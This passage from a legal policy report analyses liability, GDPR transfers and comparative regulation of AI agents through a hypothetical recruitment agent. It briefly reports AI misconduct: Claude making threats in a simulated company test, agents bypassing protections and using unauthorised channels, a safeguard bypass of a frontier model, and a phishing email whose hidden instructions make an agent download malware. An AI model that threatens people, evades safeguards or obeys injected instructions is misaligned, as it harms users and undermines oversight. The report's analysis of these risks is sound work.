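Under Article 25(1)(c), a customer can take on a provider's duties without changing any software. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company must then put the system through a conformity assessment.

To do that, the company needs information that only the original provider has. The amended Article 25(2), in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. In exchange, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system.

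The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Cedar, the invented firm that rules out every high-risk use, would probably owe its customers nothing under Article 25(2). An employer that used Cedar's agent for recruitment anyway would have a provider's duties without knowing the system as well as Cedar does. That is arguably fair to the employer, which broke the terms, but it leaves applicants with a system that the employer, now its legal provider, cannot properly assess.

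If the Commission adopts its draft guidelines unchanged, the duty to cooperate will seldom help a company that repurposes a general-purpose agent. A provider that excludes high-risk uses consistently enough to keep its agent out of the high-risk class will usually also qualify for the exception to this duty. Without such exclusions, the agent is high-risk from the start and Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply. The duty would still matter for narrower products, such as a meeting summariser whose maker didn't consider its use in recruitment, and for customers who rebrand or substantially modify a system that is already high-risk.

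Article 25(4) could fill some of this gap, because a supplier cannot avoid it by banning high-risk uses. Schnurr considers the relationship between paragraphs 2 and 4 unclear, but the wording favours the customer, since the exception applies only to "this paragraph", meaning paragraph 2. In practice, however, a supplier that has banned a use is unlikely to sign an agreement to support it.

The original provider may not know about the new use. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to report the change, and a provider with thousands of customers can't follow what all of them do. The customer may not notice the change either. For example, if staff in a personnel department rank candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise and compare the CVs, it is uncertain whether their employer has become a provider. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers.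 The concern is reasonable, although CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading.

Agents complicate this further because they can take on a high-risk task that nobody gave them. A manager might ask the office assistant to prepare next week's meetings, and the assistant might rank the five candidates due for interview. Article 25(1)(c) applies when someone modifies a system's purpose, and here it is hard to say who did. Schnurr concludes that the provision is "not well-suited" to such cases.

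### Product liability

The AI Act doesn't give the rejected applicant a right to sue, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so compensation depends on other laws. The main new law is the revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

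Much of the Directive suits agents well. Software is a product even if customers only use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A court deciding whether an agent was defective must consider the agent's ability to learn after release. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The Directive therefore covers some of the behavioural drift that the AI Act's rules on modification do not cover.

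The Directive also eases the many-hands problem for victims. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and components include digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. The Californian model would probably count as a component, and the Indian search service might too. The search service's operator could then face claims, even though the AI Act barely regulates tool operators. However, the Directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether the blank degree field was a faulty service or wrong information.

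Claimants can also prove their case more easily. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. But manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Developers will try this defence when their models behave in ways they did not expect.

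The Directive's biggest limit is that it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data.

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | Other likely claims |
|---|---|---|
| The recruitment agent rejects a qualified applicant | Not covered | Equal treatment and data protection claims against the employer |
| A coding agent's faulty update erases a family's photos | Covered, with claims against the agent's maker and perhaps the model developer | Contract with the seller |
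| An office assistant sends a company's money to the wrong account | Not covered | Contract with the seller, subject to its exclusions |
| A hospital's alarm system misses a patient's decline | Injury covered, with claims against the maker if the system was defective | Negligence claim against the hospital |

The applicant's best claims are therefore against the employer. If German law applies, a rejected applicant can seek compensation for discrimination, capped at three months' pay if they wouldn't have got the job in a fair process. Using a search tool that fails on Portuguese course titles might be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. But the applicant has only a rejection email and would first have to suspect that something went wrong.

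### Negligence, agency and contract

Outside such special rules, claimants usually have to prove fault. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs these claims.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. If every company took sensible precautions and an agent still wiped a stranger's files, the stranger would bear the loss. This is the legal version of Nissenbaum's point about bugs. But unpredictability can also help the claimant, because a company that knows it can't predict its agent may be negligent just for giving it permission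 to delete files.

Agency law makes a principal answer for an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. But a legal agent, as the US advocacy group Better Markets explains, is a person or entity with a duty to act in the principal's best interest, and software can't owe anyone a duty. Legislators could remove this obstacle by making AI agents legal persons, but a researcher writing in Undark (2026) warns that this would formalise "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they had it do. An agent with no money of its own also couldn't pay damages.

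Courts can avoid the problem by treating the agent as a company's tool. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German ruling from June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the statute settles how to divide liability among several companies. In the German case, Google both developed the AI and ran the service.

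Companies mostly settle by contract which of them is responsible for an agent. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how software developers sell their products "as-is" and disclaim all liability in long terms of service. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical goods in the twentieth century, but those for software have survived. An employer could therefore have to compensate a job applicant and be unable to recover the money from the agent's seller. The applicant has signed nothing with the seller or the developer, so their contracts neither bind the applicant nor give the applicant a claim. The Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract.

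### Whether developers or deployers should pay

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. One good reason to close them is that often only the developer can correct a fault in the model. For example, no deployer could have trained away the tendency that led Claude to make threats in Anthropic's simulated company. Another is that developers tend to have more money than deployers, so victims of a large accident are more likely to be paid if developers are liable. Gardhouse and colleagues add that US software companies have at times pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control.

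*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, Weil explained that ordinary damages deter such risks too weakly because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount adds no deterrent. He suggested strict liability, plus punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe. The argument is strong when applied to developers of the most capable models, but it has little bearing on harms such as an unfair rejection.

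The main argument for deployer liability is that the deployer decides to delegate. The Solicitors Journal article proposes that legal duties apply once an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review. The German employer chose not to have a person check the rejections and could have changed that at any time. It is also the only company the applicant can identify. If it had to pay for unfair rejections, it would have a reason to buy an agent with good logs and to limit what the agent may do alone. A developer that had to pay for all its customers' mistakes would have a reason to inspect their data or refuse useful but risky work.

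The case for holding the deployer liable is stronger for the recruitment agent. The employer should compensate the applicant and then recover the money from whichever company caused the fault. It can do so only if its contracts allow recovery and it can tell from its logs where the applicant's degree was lost. Otherwise, the employer pays for an error it could not have seen. The developer should carry more of the liability for dangerous abilities of the model itself, because a deployer can do little about them.

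Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents. Lawsuits also come after the harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing on tort law and advanced AI in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers it urgent that public bodies or neutral experts also check whether developers are investigating and reducing the risks of their models beforehand.

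## Legal analysis of actions and data that cross borders

The rejected applicant lives in Brazil, the employer is in Germany, and the database that lost the record of the degree runs in India. The agent's seller is based in Ireland, and the model's developer is in the United States. Each of these countries has a plausible reason to apply its own law. International law rarely gives one state the sole right to regulate such a case, so several sets of rules can apply to the same rejection, though far fewer states can enforce their rules against every company involved.

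### Which states' laws apply

Most technology laws rely on one of four connections between the state and the case.

| Connection | A law that uses it | Result for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company's place of establishment | GDPR, Article 3(1) | Covers the German employer and the Irish firm |
| The market where the company sells | EU AI Act, Article 2(1)(a) | Covers the Irish firm and the Californian developer |
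| An effect in the state's territory | EU AI Act, Article 2(1)(c) | May cover foreign companies that sell nothing in the EU |
| The location of the affected person | Brazil's data protection law, Article 3 | Probably covers the employer's use of the applicant's CV |

The GDPR applies to a company established in the EU even if its computers are elsewhere, and it protects people whatever their nationality or residence. The applicant therefore has GDPR rights against the German employer despite never having been to Europe.

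Brazilian law probably applies as well, and it mostly overlaps with the GDPR without conflict. Both laws let a person challenge a decision that a machine made alone, but only the GDPR requires a human to carry out the review.

### The reach of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that sell into the EU and deployers established or located there, such as the German employer. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output "is used in the Union".

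According to Recital 22, this last rule is meant to prevent evasion. If the German employer hired a recruitment company in India, which ran its own agent there and sent back a shortlist, the Act would apply to the Indian company even if it had never sold software in Europe. The rule might also cover the operator of the CV database. If its software uses AI to read CVs, the operator arguably provides an AI system whose output the employer uses in Germany.

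The rule is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own contacts. A Canadian manufacturer might tell an agent to find a cheap supplier of valves, and the agent might negotiate by email with a firm in Hamburg. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, and the manufacturer had no such intention. But the article doesn't require intent, and a recital can't override it. On the article's wording, a company could come under the Act because of a choice its agent made during a run, though the company would have few obligations under the Act for an agent that buys valves.

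The Act may give people outside the Union less protection than those inside it. If the Irish firm sold its agent only to employers in Brazil, who used the results there, the Act would probably not apply to those sales. The Act also describes the affected people it covers as those "located in the Union". Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant in Munich will be able to demand an explanation from the employer under Article 86, but the Brazilian applicant arguably will not, and would have to rely on the GDPR.

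### One CV's route under data protection law

Data protection law applies to each use of personal data, whatever model or system is involved, so disputes over risk classes matter less. It also assigns different roles. Under the GDPR, a controller determines the purposes and means of processing, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a British version of the same law. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as "the main decision makers". If two controllers jointly decide the purposes and means, the ICO expects them to set out who is responsible for what.

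The German employer decided to fill the post and chose the criteria, so it is the controller for the hiring. The Irish firm is the employer's processor if it hosts the agent. The Californian developer, which the Irish firm brought in, is a further processor.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA). Under the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 05/2021, a transfer occurs when a sender that is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question discloses the data, or makes them available, to another controller or processor in a country outside the EEA. Remote access counts, so storing a CV on a server in Frankfurt doesn't avoid a transfer if the developer's staff in California can open it.

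The table applies these conditions to the recruitment agent, assuming that the Irish firm runs it from Ireland.

| Step | Personal data sent | Recipient's likely role | Transfer under Chapter V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the Indian database by skill and experience | None | None | No |
| The database returns the applicant's CV | The CV | The employer is the controller, through its Irish processor | No, the data enter the EU |
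| The Irish firm sends the CV to the model in California | The CV | Processor | Yes |
| The agent books interviews through the US calendar | Other candidates' names, email addresses and times | Usually processor | Yes |
| The agent emails the rejection to Brazil | Name and decision | None, because the applicant is the person the data concern | No |

Small changes in a tool call can alter these answers. If the agent searched the Indian database for a candidate by name to check a reference, the query itself would be a transfer.

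Each transfer needs a legal basis. A 2023 Commission decision allows transfers to American companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. No such decision covers India, so the Irish firm would normally need the Commission's standard contractual clauses for the search by name. Under these clauses, the parties must also assess whether the laws of the recipient's country, such as those on government access to data, would prevent the recipient from meeting its obligations under them.

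A company's role can change as data moves. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company has required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can research and block attempts to bypass the safeguards. If the recruitment agent ran on Fable 5, Anthropic might hold the applicant's CV for a month for a purpose the employer did not choose. That suggests Anthropic would be a controller for the stored copy, although it could argue that processors must keep their services secure anyway. The Irish firm would face the same question if it used the CVs to improve its ranking for other customers, and it would have a weaker case for being only a processor.

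In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO listed the difficulty of determining who is controller and who is processor among the new risks. It also warned that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. In *Next steps*, the ICO describes the report as "early-stage thinking" and tells readers not to treat it as guidance.

The applicant can also use data protection law to discover the error. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, they can ask the employer for a copy of the personal data it used, which should show a CV without a degree. This works only if the applicant thinks to ask and the employer or the Irish firm kept the version that the agent received.

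### Routes that the agent chooses while it runs

The table was easy to draw up because the route was fixed. Suppose instead that the Irish firm lets the agent find its own tools. One night the agent receives a CV as a scanned image that it can't read, finds a text recognition service in Singapore and uploads the file. The service works well, and the agent scores the candidate correctly. The upload is probably still unlawful, because several duties should have come first:

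- Under Article 28, the Irish firm needs the employer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the authorisation is general, it must announce the change so that the employer can object.
- The standard contractual clauses have annexes in which the parties name each other and describe the data, the purpose and the frequency of the transfer. Somebody also has to assess the law of Singapore.
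- Under Articles 13 and 14, the employer has to tell candidates who receives their data, at least by category, and whether it intends to transfer the data abroad.

All of this assumes that a person knows the recipient, or at least the kind of recipient, before the data leave. A log would let the Irish firm reconstruct the upload afterwards and correct its records, but the firm would still lack the required contract. Article 49 allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the European Data Protection Board interprets them narrowly, and a candidate can hardly consent to the risks of a destination that nobody has chosen yet.

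The obvious remedy is for the surrounding software to restrict the agent to a list of approved tools and countries, so that it can't send a CV anywhere else. The Irish firm could also remove all personal data from any text the agent sends to unknown services. The ICO's January report supports this approach. It lists connections to databases that a task doesn't need as a sign of a poorly implemented agent, and it stresses that an agent's design affects how the law applies. A fixed list makes the agent less resourceful, which seems acceptable for recruitment. This is a much greater drawback for a general office assistant whose user wants it to deal with any website, and it is unclear how companies are to comply in such cases.

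The criticism of artifact-centric regulation only partly applies to the GDPR, which is already in force and covers the data from one tool call to the next. But the GDPR shares one weakness with the AI Act, which is that much of the compliance work has to happen before anyone knows what the agent will do.

### Making rules and enforcing them abroad

A state can make rules for people and companies outside its borders, but it can rarely enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had sunk a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when he arrived in Istanbul. The court allowed the prosecution because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship. It also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission.

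A German authority can therefore decide that EU law binds the Indian database operator, but it can't search the operator's offices or seize money from its bank in India unless Indian authorities help. In a similar case in 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

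A company with many European customers has more to lose, because an authority can fine its local subsidiary or block its sales. The AI Act also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU as a formal point of contact if they offer high-risk systems or general-purpose models (except some open-source ones). Most small tool operators have neither many European customers nor an EU representative. In practice, authorities will pursue the Irish firm and the German employer for faults that arise in India, and leave the two companies to recover what they can under their contracts.

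### The UK enquiries of October 2026

Regulators often approach foreign developers informally first. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, about recent tests and deployments of agents. The ICO made these enquiries public on 8 October. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), it pointed to reported cases in which agents bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached external systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

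The ICO is making enquiries and has not announced that any of the four broke the law. It opens formal investigations when it suspects a violation, and Poireault notes that it has done so with X and xAI over the Grok chatbot. However, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

On the same day, the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The commitments came out of two years of scrutiny of how developers train their models, and mainly concern transparency, people's data rights and safeguards. They barely cover agents, but they suggest that a regulator can influence foreign companies without a court order, since nine of the ten developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, are based outside the UK. The ICO is still monitoring whether the companies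 keep their promises.

The ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Nothing in the 37-page document is binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence under six themes. One is about what developers should tell deployers so that they can work out who is controller and who is processor. Others concern tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, and audit trails that show whose data the agent used.

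The ICO's six themes unfortunately do not include international transfers, though it is well placed to tell companies how to handle an agent that picks a foreign tool mid-task. It concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and asks for technical and organisational measures as well.

### Existing international law on cross-border harm

National authorities deal with companies, but if an agent in one country causes serious harm in another, the injured state may also have a claim against the state that let the agent operate. *AI Agents & Global Governance*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines how far existing general international law covers such harm. The organisation summarised the analysis in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in Just Security.

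The clearest rules apply to states' own conduct. A state may not use agents to cause physical damage in another country or to interfere coercively in its affairs, for instance in an election. It must also respect human rights when it uses agents, and must protect people from violations by others, including companies.

Most agents belong to companies, though, so a further duty matters more. Partnership on AI writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. States would have to try to prevent harm to other states, and to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

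The leading case, the International Court of Justice's 1949 decision in *Corfu Channel*, supports this caution. After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. The court described a state's duty not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of others. It is hard to say what a government knows about an agent that thousands of companies use. The United States could hardly have known that a recruitment agent would mishandle a Portuguese course title. Its position would be weaker if a developer had reported repeated break-ins by its agents and the government had done nothing.

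Partnership on AI identifies several gaps in international law. States are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but agents can act unpredictably. The actions of a company's agent are also not directly attributable to a state. No central body enforces international law, and political divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from acting. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights call on companies to prevent harm, but compliance is voluntary. Even a strong claim therefore depends largely on national governments and courts.

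The law of state responsibility will matter mainly for large accidents and attacks. It would do little for the applicant, because no government would bring an international claim over one lost job interview. Partnership on AI recommends that governments and companies test agents before and after deployment and set up systems that detect failures. This would help in smaller cases too, and would give a state the knowledge on which its responsibility depends.

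### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone worldwide because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

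The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". But Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

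The order relied on the American origin of the technology and the nationality of the user, connections that the AI Act and the GDPR don't use. Its legal basis is doubtful. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a user of Fable only sends and receives text, and never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of technology. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A company challenged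 the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

Whether or not it was legal, the order is the best counterexample to the claim that controlling a model is useless once companies have built agents on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for the models in internal tools, customer workflows and autonomous agents, since the restrictions could apply to any system that sent data to the models. If the Irish firm had built its agent on Fable 5, recruitment in Germany would have stopped that evening. No European authority would have had a say, and the US government would not have needed to know that the agent existed.

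The order's main weakness was that it took effect on every product built on the two models without giving anybody information about what a particular agent had done. It applied equally to an agent that broke into computers and one that booked meetings. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban even hit cyber defenders in partner countries. The later easing was more precise, but only about customers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that it permitted access for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. A government could use such a list to cut off the owner of a dangerous agent, but only if it already knew who the owner was.

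The owner could then move the agent to another model. Greenberg Traurig discusses such a switch as a way for ordinary businesses to keep working and recommends a compliance review first, but someone with a harmful agent would skip the review. The agent would keep its tools, memory and permissions. The new model might be less capable, which matters for sophisticated hacking but hardly for unfair rejections.

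Only a few governments can make a developer disable a model, because doing so requires authority over the developer. The AI Office's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn is the nearest European equivalent, but it covers only the EU market. A drawback of disabling models, according to an industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), is that foreign customers will hesitate to buy American AI if they think Washington can disable it. Some may turn to open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. A government can stop a developer from distributing new copies of such a model, but it can't switch off the copies that companies abroad already have.

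## Comparisons of the rules on agents in different jurisdictions

Outside the EU, governments have so far written more guidance than law on agents. If the Irish firm also sold its recruitment agent in Singapore, Shanghai, London and San Francisco, it would have a different document to read in each city, and most would not bind it. Two comparisons from October 2026 analyse such texts for patterns, one by close reading and the other by scoring.

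### Backer's reading of thirteen instruments

Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State, compares China's 2026 policy on agents with texts from other governments and international bodies. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), describes a "structured comparative reading" of thirteen instruments issued between late 2024 and mid-2026. They include laws from the EU and Japan, US presidential orders, a UN resolution and a guide for Canadian government employees. Backer traces the terms these instruments share to the institutions that use them and infers what each government wants governance to achieve.

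He finds that the jurisdictions share words such as "oversight" and "accountability" but use them for different purposes. He associates the EU with fundamental rights, Singapore with market integrity, China with modernisation under the party-state, and the United States with market sovereignty and national security. If he is right, a firm can't assume that human oversight designed for one country will satisfy another. A recruiter in Germany oversees the agent to protect applicants, whereas a cybersecurity agency would mainly want the overseer to notice intruders.

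Such readings are hard to check, since another lawyer might see industrial policy where Backer sees market integrity. The selection is also looser than it appears, because some of the fifteen instruments that the abstract names besides the Chinese one are older than late 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, for example, dates from October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This weakens Backer's suggestion that governments acted at nearly the same time because they all recognised that existing frameworks were inadequate for agents. He also concedes that the operative texts may differ less than the rhetoric around them, and only a comparison of individual duties could show whether they do.

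### Scores for eight layers of an AI system

The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* scores six regimes: the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, Chinese regulation, US federal and state law, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. It divides an AI system into four classical layers (source data, retrieval, the model and its output) and four agentic ones (memory, the agent itself, its actions and the feedback from them).

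A regime scores 0 on a layer if no provision covers it, 1 if a provision covers it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if a general duty covers it, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it. The regimes average 1.9 on the classical layers and 1.0 on the agentic ones. The agent layer has the lowest average, 0.3, and four of the six regimes score 0 on it, because no instrument defines how one system delegates authority to another. Actions average 0.8 because the laws cover them through general duties and stop buttons but never require authorisation for each action.

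The paper presents its scores as interpretations and gives the basis for each one, so readers can change a score and recompute the averages. Some scores need correcting. NIST's framework gets a 3 for both the model and the output, although it is voluntary and the scale limits voluntary guidance to a 1. Without the two voluntary instruments, the four legal regimes still average 1.8 on one half and 0.8 on the other, so that error does not explain the gap.

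The count of four zeros is less reliable. NIST's framework gets a 1 on the agent layer for mentioning agents, while China gets a 0 even though, according to the paper, one of its frameworks names them. China's score also does not seem to reflect its May 2026 policy on agents. Raising China's score to 1 would leave three regimes at zero and increase the layer's average from 0.3 to 0.5.

The scoring table also has no row for tools and external systems, which the book elsewhere lists as a separate layer, so it cannot show how the regimes treat tool operators. The agent-layer score mostly reflects whether a law addresses delegation between systems, so a regime that scores zero may still regulate agents. The AI Act scores zero on this layer, for example, but its high-risk rules will require logs and human oversight for the recruitment agent.

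The feedback layer covers what a firm learns after release. The AI Act, China's rules and NIST's framework each score 2 on it, their highest score on any agentic layer. By this measure, monitoring is the part of these regimes that suits agents best, although a general duty to monitor may still miss a lot.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them.

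IMDA considers an agent riskier if it can change data as well as read it, if it can reach outside systems, or if its actions are hard to reverse. The office assistant that gained access to a bank account would count as riskier in Singapore, although its legal class under the AI Act would stay the same. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, prescribing a fixed procedure for routine work, and preparing a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

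IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. Under this advice, a recruiter would have had to approve the rejection email to the Brazilian applicant. IMDA wants approval requests to be short because people tire of reading logs, but a short request might have shown the recruiter the low score without the blank degree field. IMDA suggests regular audits to check whether human oversight still works.

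IMDA advises organisations to release an agent gradually after testing, for instance to experienced users first or only in lower-risk internal systems. The organisation should then log the agent's behaviour, starting with high-risk actions such as payments, and set alerts for unusual patterns. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it. Testing should continue after release to detect changes in the model or its environment.

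These measures could have caught the faulty CV database if someone had thought to track how many candidates appeared to have no degree. IMDA acknowledges that firms struggle to get useful information from very large logs, particularly in real time.

The framework also lists tool providers as part of the supply chain, alongside model developers and sellers. It advises deployers to set security and performance terms in their contracts and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. But the monitoring results stay with the company, which could follow the entire framework without any authority learning that the agent exists.

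The framework has already changed. IMDA called it a living document and invited case studies, and Backer's comparison uses version 1.5.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua, the state news agency, describes the text as guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Many of the requirements in the Opinions are instructions to study or explore something, so firms will have to wait for later rules and standards to learn their exact duties.

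China's policy framework deals with agents more directly than the AI Act does. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, item 6 distinguishes decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to have the final say. An employer using an agent to screen job applicants would have to decide which category a rejection belongs to. The applicant would gain little from the user's final say, because the user is the employer.

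Item 11 sets out two tiers. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the authorities are to determine the permitted uses and may require filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Item 11 doesn't mention recruitment, so a recruitment agent that is high-risk in Germany might count as office software in Shanghai.

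Other items cover the use of agents after release. The government plans to explore traceable records of agents' behaviour in key applications, and item 9 extends security management to calls to outside services and extension tools. It also proposes early warnings about faults in the supply chain. If the warning system covered quality faults as well as security faults, it could in principle alert every user of a CV database to a change in its format.

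The same government bodies also promote agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks, and also cites the State Council's target of over 70 percent adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027. That target gives officials a reason to keep the list of sensitive sectors short. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

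### The UK regulators and the Five Eyes agencies

British regulators apply existing law to agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for data protection (ICO), competition and consumer protection (CMA), financial services (FCA) and communications (Ofcom). In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026), all four regulators agree that agents fall within their regimes and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a firm's responsibility, though the paper is expressly not a statement of policy.

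In the DRCF's example, a retailer's shopping assistant could come under four regulators. The ICO would look at its handling of personal data, and the FCA might become involved if the assistant recommended store credit. Ofcom might have to treat the assistant as a search engine if it searched several websites, and the CMA could examine refunds, contract terms or collusion on prices.

The CMA has given the most practical advice on what to do after an agent is released. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA expects companies to hold regular human-led reviews of an agent's performance, including its pricing information and handling of refunds, and to correct any problem promptly. The guidance is not itself law, but it explains existing consumer law. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover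 for breaking consumer law, whether a person or an AI system did it.

Rules on conduct avoid much of the difficulty with behavioural drift. If an agent misleads customers about refunds, the retailer is liable whether the cause is a new model, an old memory or a change in another company's database. However, breaches can go undetected because regulators often depend on complaints, and the DRCF expects that consumers may find it harder to work out which organisation to contact when several agents are involved. Consumer law also would not help the applicant in the recruitment example, who isn't a consumer.

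Britain also signed joint guidance with its Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May with the five other agencies involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents in small steps, use them only for low-risk tasks, strictly limit their access and monitor them continuously.

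The agencies are mainly concerned with attackers. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a criminal hides instructions in a phishing email, and an agent that reads the inbox downloads malware. Monitoring for such attacks might miss the blank degree field, because no attack caused it.

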